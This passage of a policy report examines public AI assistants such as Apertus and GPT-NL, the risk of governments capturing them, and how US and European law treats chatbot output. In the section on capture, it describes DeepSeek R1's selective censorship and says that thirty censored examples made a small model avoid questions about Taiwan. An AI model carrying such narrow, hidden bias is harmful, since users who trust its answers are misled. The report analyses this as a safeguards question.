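| Average score out of 6, same 20 questions | 4.40 | 4.70 | 4.90 | 5.15 |
| Good answers to users' own questions | 40% | 59% | 70% | 87% |
| Faithfulness to the source documents (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Apertus 1.5 was therefore still behind a cheap OpenAI model that was two years old. Differences in setup also contributed to the gap. Apertus costs about four times as much per unit of text as Luna, so Liip gave it half as much source material, and the two versions used different search software. When asked who the mayor was, Apertus replied that its documents did not name the person, while Luna gave the right name. Refusals like this also lowered the faithfulness score. On 25 questions from real users that Liip put to both systems, the averages were much closer, at 4.92 and 5.08.

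An engineer quoted in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* estimated that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at release. In the Apertus team's own tests, the large version also scored well below similarly sized downloadable models in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

Apertus has passed 4 million downloads. Its community lead knows of at least 70 deployments and more than 100 adapted versions, including one for South-East Asian languages. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate official documents, and Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, uses it to prepare local political news for a newsletter, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). But downloads are a poor measure of how many people read its answers, since one developer can download a model many times. For version 1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative lists about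 699,000 recent downloads of the small model and 8,000 of the large one. The public can chat with Apertus for free through an organisation called Public AI. Public AI set aside 115,000 hours of chip time for the launch month with help from partners led by Amazon Web Services, according to its *With love, from Switzerland* (2025), so the service relied partly on a large American company.

The Dutch equivalent, GPT-NL, is much smaller. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) gives a public budget of €13.5 million and a team of around 25 people. A presentation by GPT-NL (2026) describes training on 88 chips with about 540 billion tokens, or fragments of text, whereas the first Apertus was trained on 15 trillion. In early results, GPT-NL was better at summarising than GPT-3, a model from 2020. Five organisations began testing it in February 2026. One test involves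 Gem, a virtual assistant that nearly 30 Dutch municipalities use. In November the publisher DPG Media was trying GPT-NL in a newsroom, according to TNO, the research organisation that leads the project.

Other governments are following. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, has just released an open model, Prelude 9B, with its training code and logs (WATTBA, *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt*, 2026). South Korea plans to launch a free chatbot based on domestic technology. Nearly 23 million people there already use ChatGPT (The Express Tribune, 2026).

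### Archives opened on set terms

A government could instead let others build the models and supply good text, as the Netherlands has done for GPT-NL. The Dutch national library has given the project out-of-copyright Dutch writing and has had a seat on its content board since 2024, which gives the library a say in the model's development (CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026)). In June, the library also began testing an assistant for its own collection, using only material more than 140 years old. Such text can teach a model Dutch history and usage, but it won't help people decide current local questions, such as whether to support a tram line.

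The GPT-NL team turned to private publishers for recent material. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) describes an agreement covering more than 30 national and regional news titles, which TNO expected to double the high-quality Dutch text available for training. The team pays the publishers and has built in measures to stop users from extracting the articles. A publisher can withdraw, but the team can't retrain the model each time, so it keeps paying that publisher until the next version comes out.

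The payments had to fit the project's small budget, and so far the archives have reached only the pilot users. In June the library expected a public version of GPT-NL by the end of 2026.

A broadcaster could reach far more people by opening its archive to commercial assistants. The BBC blocks AI companies, but IPPR's *Levelling the playing field* found that ChatGPT still answers questions about BBC reporting from secondary sources, which increases the risk of misrepresentation. The BBC could offer its archive to every assistant on the same terms, such as clear attribution and regular usage figures. Users would probably get more accurate answers, but the market as a whole might become less varied because every assistant would draw on the same newsroom.

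### How a public option could add diversity

The simplest way for a public assistant to add diversity is for people to use it. Measured by the October web visits in the ownership section, the market was equivalent to about 2.5 equal firms. If a public assistant took 1% of visits evenly from the others, and its answers had nothing in common with theirs, that figure would rise by only 0.05. With 10% of visits, it would rise to about 3.0. Swedish Radio's figures suggest that even 1% would be hard to reach. Many public broadcasters in Europe began as monopolies and already had a mass audience when commercial rivals arrived, whereas a public assistant has to win its users from ChatGPT.

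A public assistant adds little if its answers match those of its rivals. Neo draws on different sources, but Truth Social's search tool cited very different outlets and still gave similar answers. Apertus has its own base model, and about 40% of its training text is in languages other than English. Xu and colleagues call pluralism a founding goal and use the word to mean broad coverage of languages and cultures. That coverage could bring in views that English text lacks, but their tests measure things like knowledge and instruction following, not the range of political views. Apertus was also trained on preference data in which a judge model scored answers from a pool of models. Training on other models' output is one possible reason that assistants give similar answers. The developers have published this data, so outside researchers can investigate how much it narrowed Apertus's answers,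 which they can't do with ChatGPT.

Rivals might also improve in response. Some evidence for this comes from television. *Media Systems and the Political Information Environment* (Toril Aalberg and colleagues, 2010) compared schedules in five European countries and the United States. Leading commercial channels in Europe showed more news at peak hours than the American networks. Competition with public channels is one explanation, but some of the European channels' licences also required them to show news.

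There is much less evidence for assistants. A public option usually puts pressure on rivals by being better or cheaper, and in Liip's test Apertus was neither. GPT-NL may have more influence through its agreement with publishers, which weakens the argument that developers can't pay for news. The project's product manager says other European governments have asked how the agreement works, but that is a response from governments rather than competitors.

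### The cost of keeping pace and the risk of duplication

An AI model is out of date within months, far sooner than a television transmitter, which lasts for decades. Computer Weekly's report concludes that €13.5 million is not enough to build a model that competes with the leading ones. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources. A critic quoted by SwissCommunity put its cost at ten million francs and called the result a "modern art performance". A supporter replied that the first American and Chinese models were also far from perfect, and predicted that Apertus would be useful in two or three years. Commercial models will also improve in that time, which weakens the supporter's argument.

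A better defence is that a public model doesn't need to be the best at everything. Artificialy, a Swiss company, told Swissinfo that it often prefers Apertus for translation between the national languages and for sensitive documents. Governments can also adapt someone else's downloadable model, which costs much less than training their own. The adapted model would depend on the original developer's choice of training text, and would add less diversity to the market.

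The other economic objection is that the public would be paying for what companies already provide free. Regulators have stopped public broadcasters on similar grounds. In 2007 the BBC, ITV and Channel 4 proposed Project Kangaroo, a shared streaming service, and the British competition authority blocked it because it would be too powerful. IPPR regards that decision as a mistake, since Netflix had only just begun streaming. Annika Sehl and colleagues examined commercial television and online news across the European Union in *Crowding out* (2020) and found little or no support for the claim that public media drive out private ones.

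A public assistant could harm private newspapers more directly than a public channel does, because it could summarise their reporting and draw away their readers. Swedish Radio avoids this by using only its own journalism, while GPT-NL pays publishers for theirs. South Korea's plan gives priority to services that foreign platforms don't offer, which reduces duplication but might also leave out news.

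### Capture by government

The most serious objection to a public assistant is that a government could use it to influence voters. *Growing threats to media pluralism and the independence of the media* (Grippo, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, describes media capture as political and business interests taking over regulators, funding, public media and most private outlets to stay in power. In 2024 the assembly expressed particular concern about Hungary, Poland and Serbia.

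DeepSeek's R1 suggests what a captured model would look like. DeepSeek is a private company, but Chinese rules require AI services offered to the public to uphold the state's values. As described earlier, R1 censored more in some languages than in others, and did not censor when summarising or translating articles on sensitive subjects. A captured public model could likewise avoid questions about a minister's finances but translate Ticino's documents well, giving most users no reason to distrust it.

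Capturing a model also takes fewer people than capturing a broadcaster. A government that wants to control a newsroom has to replace editors, and journalists may resign or tell the public. Thirty censored examples were enough to make a small model avoid questions about Taiwan. R1 shows how narrow and inconspicuous such a change could be, but not how likely it is in a democracy, where courts and the press can expose it.

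A public assistant can favour the government without anyone intending it to. Liip's chatbot searches only the city of Zurich's own website. That is sensible for questions about paper collection, but a resident who asked about a disputed tram line would get the city's side. GPT-NL is also not fully independent. Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026) describes the interior ministry as leading the work, and the same ministry financed three of the first five pilots. That arrangement is reasonable for software that helps officials write letters, but for an assistant that answers political questions, it would put the government much closer to the editors than public broadcasting normally allows.

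### Safeguards

The main European safeguard is Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025. It requires member states to ensure that public broadcasters are editorially and functionally independent and offer a plurality of information and opinions. Managers must be appointed through open procedures, for terms long enough to protect the broadcaster's independence. They may be dismissed early only in exceptional cases, and must be given reasons and the right to go to court. Funding must be adequate, sustainable and predictable, under criteria set in advance. An independent body, or another mechanism free from government influence, must monitor compliance and publish the results. Grippo would add a role for civil society in appointments and common methods for checking public broadcasters' internal pluralism.

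These rules protect an assistant only if they apply to the people who control its answers. An independent director is little use if a ministry's contractor writes the system prompt. The board would need authority over the prompt, the fine-tuning guidelines and the choice of sources, and it would have to publish every change. Apertus's developers already do some of this by publishing the chatbot's system prompt and the charter of values that guides the later stages of training.

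Releasing the model adds a protection that broadcasting never had. A government can't alter copies that people have already downloaded, and outsiders can compare each new version with the last. R1's release let researchers measure its censorship and let Perplexity remove most of it. People who use a hosted assistant are less protected, because its operator can add instructions or filters.

Article 5 applies to public service media providers. Swedish Radio is one, so there is a good case that the article covers its chatbot. A university or research institute that develops a model is not a public service media provider, and Switzerland is also outside the European Union. A government that wanted the same protection for a public model would have to write it into the law that funds the model, including a multi-year budget and limits on the government's power to dismiss the people in charge.

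## Whether the law treats an assistant's answer as the provider's own speech

A government can attach conditions to a model it pays for. Imposing similar conditions on OpenAI or Google is harder, because the companies can challenge the conditions as limits on free speech. The outcome would depend largely on whether the law treats an assistant's answer as the company's own speech.

If an assistant's answer is the provider's own speech, like a newspaper article, the provider is responsible for its content, but the state can rarely dictate that content. If the provider carries other people's speech, as a cable network does, the state can more easily impose duties on it, but the provider usually isn't liable for the content. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from most liability for information that someone else supplied.

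Section 230 generally protects social networks from liability for their users' posts, and the Supreme Court has treated the way some of them arrange those posts as protected expression. Providers of AI assistants have a weaker claim to Section 230 protection because their assistants compose the text themselves.

### Four American precedents

Four Supreme Court decisions are relevant to two possible duties. A citation duty would require an assistant to name and link to the news outlets whose reporting it uses. A balance duty would require its default answers on contested questions to set out the main views.

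*Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) began when a Pennsylvania radio station broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook. The FCC ordered the station to give Cook free airtime to reply. The Supreme Court upheld the order and the fairness doctrine behind it because broadcast frequencies were scarce. It reasoned that the government had to choose a few licence holders from many applicants, so it could require them to share the airwaves. The Court also put listeners' rights before the broadcaster's.

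Both duties would probably survive on that reasoning. But assistants are not scarce in this sense, and in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Court refused to apply the scarcity argument to the internet. The problem with assistants is concentration, which the Court had already considered in a case about newspapers.

In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), a candidate for the Florida legislature relied on a state law that gave candidates free space to answer a newspaper's attacks. His lawyers argued that a few owners controlled most of the press and that the public had lost any real chance to reply. The Court described this argument at length but unanimously struck down the law, because deciding what goes into a newspaper is the editor's job. The law also made newspapers spend money and give up space, but the Court would have rejected it even without those burdens. Under this ruling, Baker's argument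 for dispersing media power could not justify forcing a newspaper to publish a reply.

If the assistant's text is the provider's own speech, a balance duty would be much like the Florida law in *Tornillo*, since it would force the provider to add opposing views. That ruling did not depend on space, so it could apply even though an assistant has more room than a newspaper page. A citation duty requires less because the name of a source is a fact, not an opinion. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government may require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the burden is reasonable. That case was about a lawyer's advertisements, and courts might not extend it to answers about politics. A duty to link to an outlet that the assistant had not used would be closer to *Tornillo*, since it would override the provider's choice of material.

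The two *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* rulings on cable must-carry rules are the best precedents for a citation duty. In 1994 the Court held that cable operators are speakers, but it applied a less strict test than it uses for laws that regulate opinions, because the rules protected stations whatever they broadcast and an operator's wire gave it control over nearly all the television entering a subscriber's home. Viewers were also unlikely to assume that the operator agreed with every channel. The Court asked for more evidence, and in 1997 it upheld the rules by five votes to four. By then the record showed that 94.5% of cable systems had not dropped any programming to comply.

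A citation duty based on whether an outlet has reporters in the city would likewise ignore the outlet's opinions, and a link takes up little space. Legislators would need evidence that local newsrooms are losing readers to assistants and that links would help. The second claim is doubtful while so few people click links. The bottleneck is also harder to prove, because a resident can open a rival assistant in seconds, whereas a cable subscriber in 1994 could not easily switch to another cable company. *Turner* offers little support for a balance duty, because an official cannot tell whether an answer about the tram is balanced without judging the opinions in it. Courts apply their strictest test to laws that require such judgments, and few survive.

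*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social networks could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority also said that feeds such as Facebook's are expressive when the company applies its own standards to their content, and that a state may not interfere with them to achieve its preferred balance of views.

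Under *Moody*, a duty to present balanced views would probably fail even if an assistant only arranged other people's speech. The label "carriage" would therefore help an American regulator less than it did in the 1990s. A duty to cite particular outlets would also be at risk, because choosing which sources to cite resembles a platform's choice of which posts to show. A duty to name the sources the assistant has already used would be safer.

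The majority did not decide how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform's owner tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which posts qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic set standards for political answers and test their models against them, so their assistants look more like the feeds the majority protected. Barrett's question would apply more to a retrieval system that ranks pages only by relevance.

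### Rulings on chatbot output

Lower courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who killed himself sued the company behind the chatbot he had been using. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the case, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. According to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the American free speech group FIRE, she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output of language models is speech.

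Her decision was narrower than that phrase suggests. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that she was ruling on an early motion, and that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She treated the app as a product for some claims but did not hold that it is one. The case settled in January 2026, before any appeal court could review her reasoning. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls the ruling a "punt". *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025), by the law firm Davis+Gilbert, contrasts it with a Georgia state court decision that suggested chatbot output could be expressive speech.

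Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* notes that Judge Conway did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. A provider could use that right to challenge pluralism rules even if courts decide that neither the model nor its provider is speaking. In *Red Lion*, listeners' rights supported regulation, but a provider could argue that a duty of balance violates those rights by changing the answers people asked for.

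Treating an assistant's answer as the provider's own speech could protect the provider from many lawsuits as well as from compelled speech. If the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most claims for negligence and similar wrongs would probably fail, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. The provider could still face defamation claims. Litigants continue to dispute whether the First Amendment applies. In October 2026, a widow whose husband died in the shooting at Florida State University told a federal court that it could not shield OpenAI from her suit (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

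Courts have good reasons to give an assistant's output some protection. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that without that protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold 2026) argues that treating output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what an assistant may tell people. Missouri's demand that AI companies explain their chatbots' rankings of Trump shows the worry is realistic. But protection doesn't rule out all regulation. Cable operators were speakers in *Turner* and still had to carry local stations.

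### The European duty to secure pluralism

European human rights law differs because it can require the state to act. The Italian company Centro Europa 7 won a national television licence in 1999 but could not broadcast for about ten years because the authorities left the frequencies with existing channels. In *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had violated the company's freedom of expression. Besides allowing several channels in theory, states had to create a legal framework that gave new broadcasters effective access, so that programmes reflected the variety of opinions in society as far as possible.

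In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the same court accepted a strict duty of political balance and found no violation when Moldova revoked a television channel's licence for repeatedly breaching it. The channel's news was plainly its own speech, so in Europe, classifying content as the provider's own speech does not settle whether the state may require balance. The penalty has to be proportionate, and the regulator has to be independent enough for people to trust its judgement.

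Both cases concerned broadcasters. No supreme court had ruled on how far regulation of AI-generated content may go when the German law professors Oster and Busch (2026) reviewed the question for Germany's media authorities in June, in *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*. They expect courts to protect an answer more strongly the more closely it can be traced to a human decision. Courts would weigh that protection against other interests, including preventing one-sided power over public opinion.

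### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU has brought ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, a law written for services that carry other people's content. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the service qualified on 31 August 2026 because its declared number of EU users passed the threshold. The legal basis is that ChatGPT can search the web. The Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format, so a written answer can count as a search result just as a list of links can. The Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

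The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine rather than a very large online platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the platform category would have treated a model's output as third-party material and brought the protection from liability that platforms have for their users' posts. As a search engine, ChatGPT has the Act's duties but a much weaker claim to that protection. Oster and Busch also conclude that the Act's liability exemptions don't directly cover AI answers, because they apply to information that a user provides.

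OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess the risks from its service at least once a year, reduce them, and pay for independent audits. The law firm Slaughter and May adds that OpenAI must also assess those risks before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. The firm expects the decision to matter for any large assistant that searches the web.

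Article 34(1)(b) of the Digital Services Act requires a provider to consider media pluralism, among other fundamental rights, in its risk assessment. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) concludes that OpenAI should therefore examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. For example, if ChatGPT never cites public broadcasters in EU countries, OpenAI would have to consider whether that is a risk and what to do about it.

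This is a much looser obligation than must-carry or a balance duty. The Act sets no minimum number of sources or views, and OpenAI writes the first assessment of its own service. An assessment of one assistant can't show whether several assistants lean the same way. The Commission can demand changes, but Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) estimates that investigations under the Act typically take 18 to 24 months, even slower than Arcom's case against CNews. *Searching for Answers* also warns that the Commission's enforcement is vulnerable to outside pressure, particularly from the United States, because the Commission is a political body.

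Access to data may prove more useful at first. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request unpublished data from OpenAI if they need it to study systemic risks. They could ask how many political questions Europeans put to ChatGPT and which sites its search retrieves but never cites. The number of questions would help supply the missing weights for a measure of effective voices. OpenAI can invoke trade-secret safeguards. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by reducing clicks to news sites.

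Article 40(12) also gives unvetted researchers, including those at nonprofits, a right to publicly accessible data. That right is less useful for studying an assistant than a social network, because most of an assistant's answers are private.

### Answers given without a search

It is less certain that the Act covers answers ChatGPT gives without searching the web. In Stan's example of a local election, a request for the candidates' names should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, even though it could influence the user far more.

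Before the designation, free speech scholar Joan Barata argued in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. He said the law should distinguish tools that help people search from those that deliver elaborate answers, even if the answers draw on a search.

Vermeulen and Lemoine see two ways the Act could reach the chat function. The Act requires an assessment of a service's "related systems", and the chat function may be one. Even if it isn't, the same model both chats and writes answers after a search, so a proper assessment would have to examine its design. They also note that the Commission's decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. But they compare it with the Commission's decision on Snapchat, which designated the social network and not the messaging service, a precedent that could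 help OpenAI.

The boundary would be awkward in practice. ChatGPT might search when a resident asks what the tram will cost, but answer from training when they ask whether it is worth the money. The resident may not notice the difference, and the provider's software often decides whether to search. A rule that depended on retrieval would give a provider some reason to answer contested questions without searching, and users would then lose the links that let them check the answer.

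Oster and Busch doubt that the Act covers an AI assistant's answers, even when the assistant runs a search first. The Act requires a search engine to be an intermediary, and they think a provider that writes the answer itself is not one. They concede that the other side has strong arguments. Legislators adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched, and probably would have included such services if they had foreseen them. Two related EU laws define search engines without requiring them to be intermediaries. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, OpenAI has to follow the Commission's reading, but it could challenge a fine based on that reading.

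### The German gap and a proposed category

German courts have moved towards treating automated text as the operator's own. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible for its autocomplete suggestions, but required it to act only after learning of a violation. On 28 May 2026 a Munich regional court ruled that an AI Overview was Google's own statement and declined to apply the more lenient autocomplete rule.

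Oster and Busch reach the same general conclusion. A claim that a model has invented has no outside author. Even an accurate summary of an academic article is a new text, and the article's author might disagree with it. They make an exception for clearly marked quotations, where the assistant only passes on someone else's words.

Classifying an assistant's answer as the provider's own speech makes the provider liable under ordinary law but removes the duties best suited to protecting pluralism. The Interstate Media Treaty's transparency and non-discrimination rules apply to intermediaries, so they mostly don't cover the text of an AI answer. Oster and Busch give the example of an assistant that spreads invented claims before a federal election. German law has no general rule against publishing falsehoods, so the authorities can do little unless the claims defame someone or break another specific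 law. Journalistic standards don't apply either, because German law reserves them for content under human editorial control.

If a link only offers further reading, the provider is an intermediary and may not discriminate between news outlets. But a link that supports a particular claim in the answer becomes part of the provider's own content, so the non-discrimination rule no longer applies. An assistant that cited the local paper for each claim about the tram could therefore have fewer duties towards the paper than one that listed a few loosely related pages under its answer. Oster and Busch think links usually just offer further reading, but a legal duty to cite sources precisely would make links that support particular claims more common.

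They propose to solve the problem with a separate category for AI search services, which would no longer have to fit the definition of either a publisher or an intermediary. Its providers would

- be responsible for their answers and take technical measures against invented or systematically distorted content
- name and link their sources
- disclose information about how they train their models
- treat journalistic outlets without discrimination
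- make especially trustworthy sources, such as public broadcasters, easy to find
- tell users when an answer is tailored to their presumed interests

The duties to name sources and explain personalisation are the easiest to justify, because a regulator can check compliance without ruling on political views. The duty to prevent distortion is much vaguer. Oster and Busch would let providers choose the method, but someone would still have to decide what an undistorted answer about the tram looks like. They also find good arguments for giving providers the same liability protection as hosting services, because no human controls each answer, yet their list of duties makes providers responsible. A legislator would have to choose between these positions or define when responsibility begins.

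The German states can make such rules because the EU has no power to harmonise national laws on media pluralism. Oster and Busch advise the states to base the duties explicitly on pluralism to avoid a conflict with the Digital Services Act. The duties would fit naturally in the second part of a planned digital media treaty, which was still at the discussion stage in June 2026. The most recent treaty document Oster and Busch cite, a discussion paper for an October 2025 meeting of the states' broadcasting commission, outlined some of these ideas but was not an agreed text. All 16 states and their parliaments would have to approve a treaty.

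### Whether there is an editor to regulate

All these rules assume that somebody makes decisions about an assistant's answers that a law could influence, which Abiri and Towfigh dispute. They argue that media law regulates editorial choices by identifiable people, whereas generative AI has "no editorial gate to regulate and no discrete decision to review". If a newspaper leaves out the opponents of a tram line, an editor has made that choice, but a model's omission of them may result from billions of adjustable numbers that nobody can examine one by one. One company may have trained the model, another fine-tuned it and a third put it in a product. Abiri and Towfigh conclude that rules about answers come too late, and that the law has to regulate how developers build models.

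The division of responsibility between Perplexity and Truth Social is an obstacle for regulators. Perplexity was uncertain about Truth Social's settings, and a regulator that questioned only one of the companies might never find out which had narrowed the sources.

In other respects, the argument overstates how much media law depends on single decisions. Arcom found a persistent imbalance at CNews without tracing it to a particular editor's order, and a regulator could judge a sample of an assistant's answers in the same way. German courts have also found a decision on which to base liability. Oster and Busch cite a court in Kiel, which held that a company could not disown false statements its system generated, because the company had deliberately chosen to answer users' queries with AI.

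Many of the choices behind an answer are also easy to identify, such as xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt, the limits on Truth Social's sources and the guidelines that developers write for fine-tuning. Through these choices, companies set a policy for millions of answers instead of approving each one.

Abiri and Towfigh's own remedy depends on such choices. They want the law to address the composition of training data, the methods that align models with human values, and model architecture. To show that this is feasible, they cite work by Feng and colleagues in which a general model draws on smaller models trained on the texts of particular communities. If developers can make a model more pluralistic in this way, they are making decisions that a law could address, and the disagreement is about which decisions matter most.

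On that narrower question, Abiri and Towfigh have a stronger case. Nearly all the models that Americans rated leaned the same way, and there is no evidence that the companies agreed on it. Neither a rule against deliberate favouritism nor a duty to publish system prompts would catch a lean that nobody intended. A regulator would have to measure the lean in the answers, then ask developers what in the models' training might explain it. Developers may not know, since researchers still can't say how much of the similarity between models comes from shared training text.

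In the United States, a regulator that identifies an editor behind a chatbot's answers also strengthens the provider's First Amendment defense. EFF argues that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words because human choices shape them. If a regulator proves that OpenAI decides how ChatGPT discusses the tram, ChatGPT looks more like the newspaper in *Tornillo* or the feeds in *Moody*. A law that told developers which viewpoints to include in their training data would face the same objection, because it would regulate the choice of material at an earlier stage. In Europe the same proof would strengthen the provider's free expression claim, but a court would still weigh that claim against the public's interest in pluralism, as the European Court of Human Rights did after Moldova took a channel off the air.
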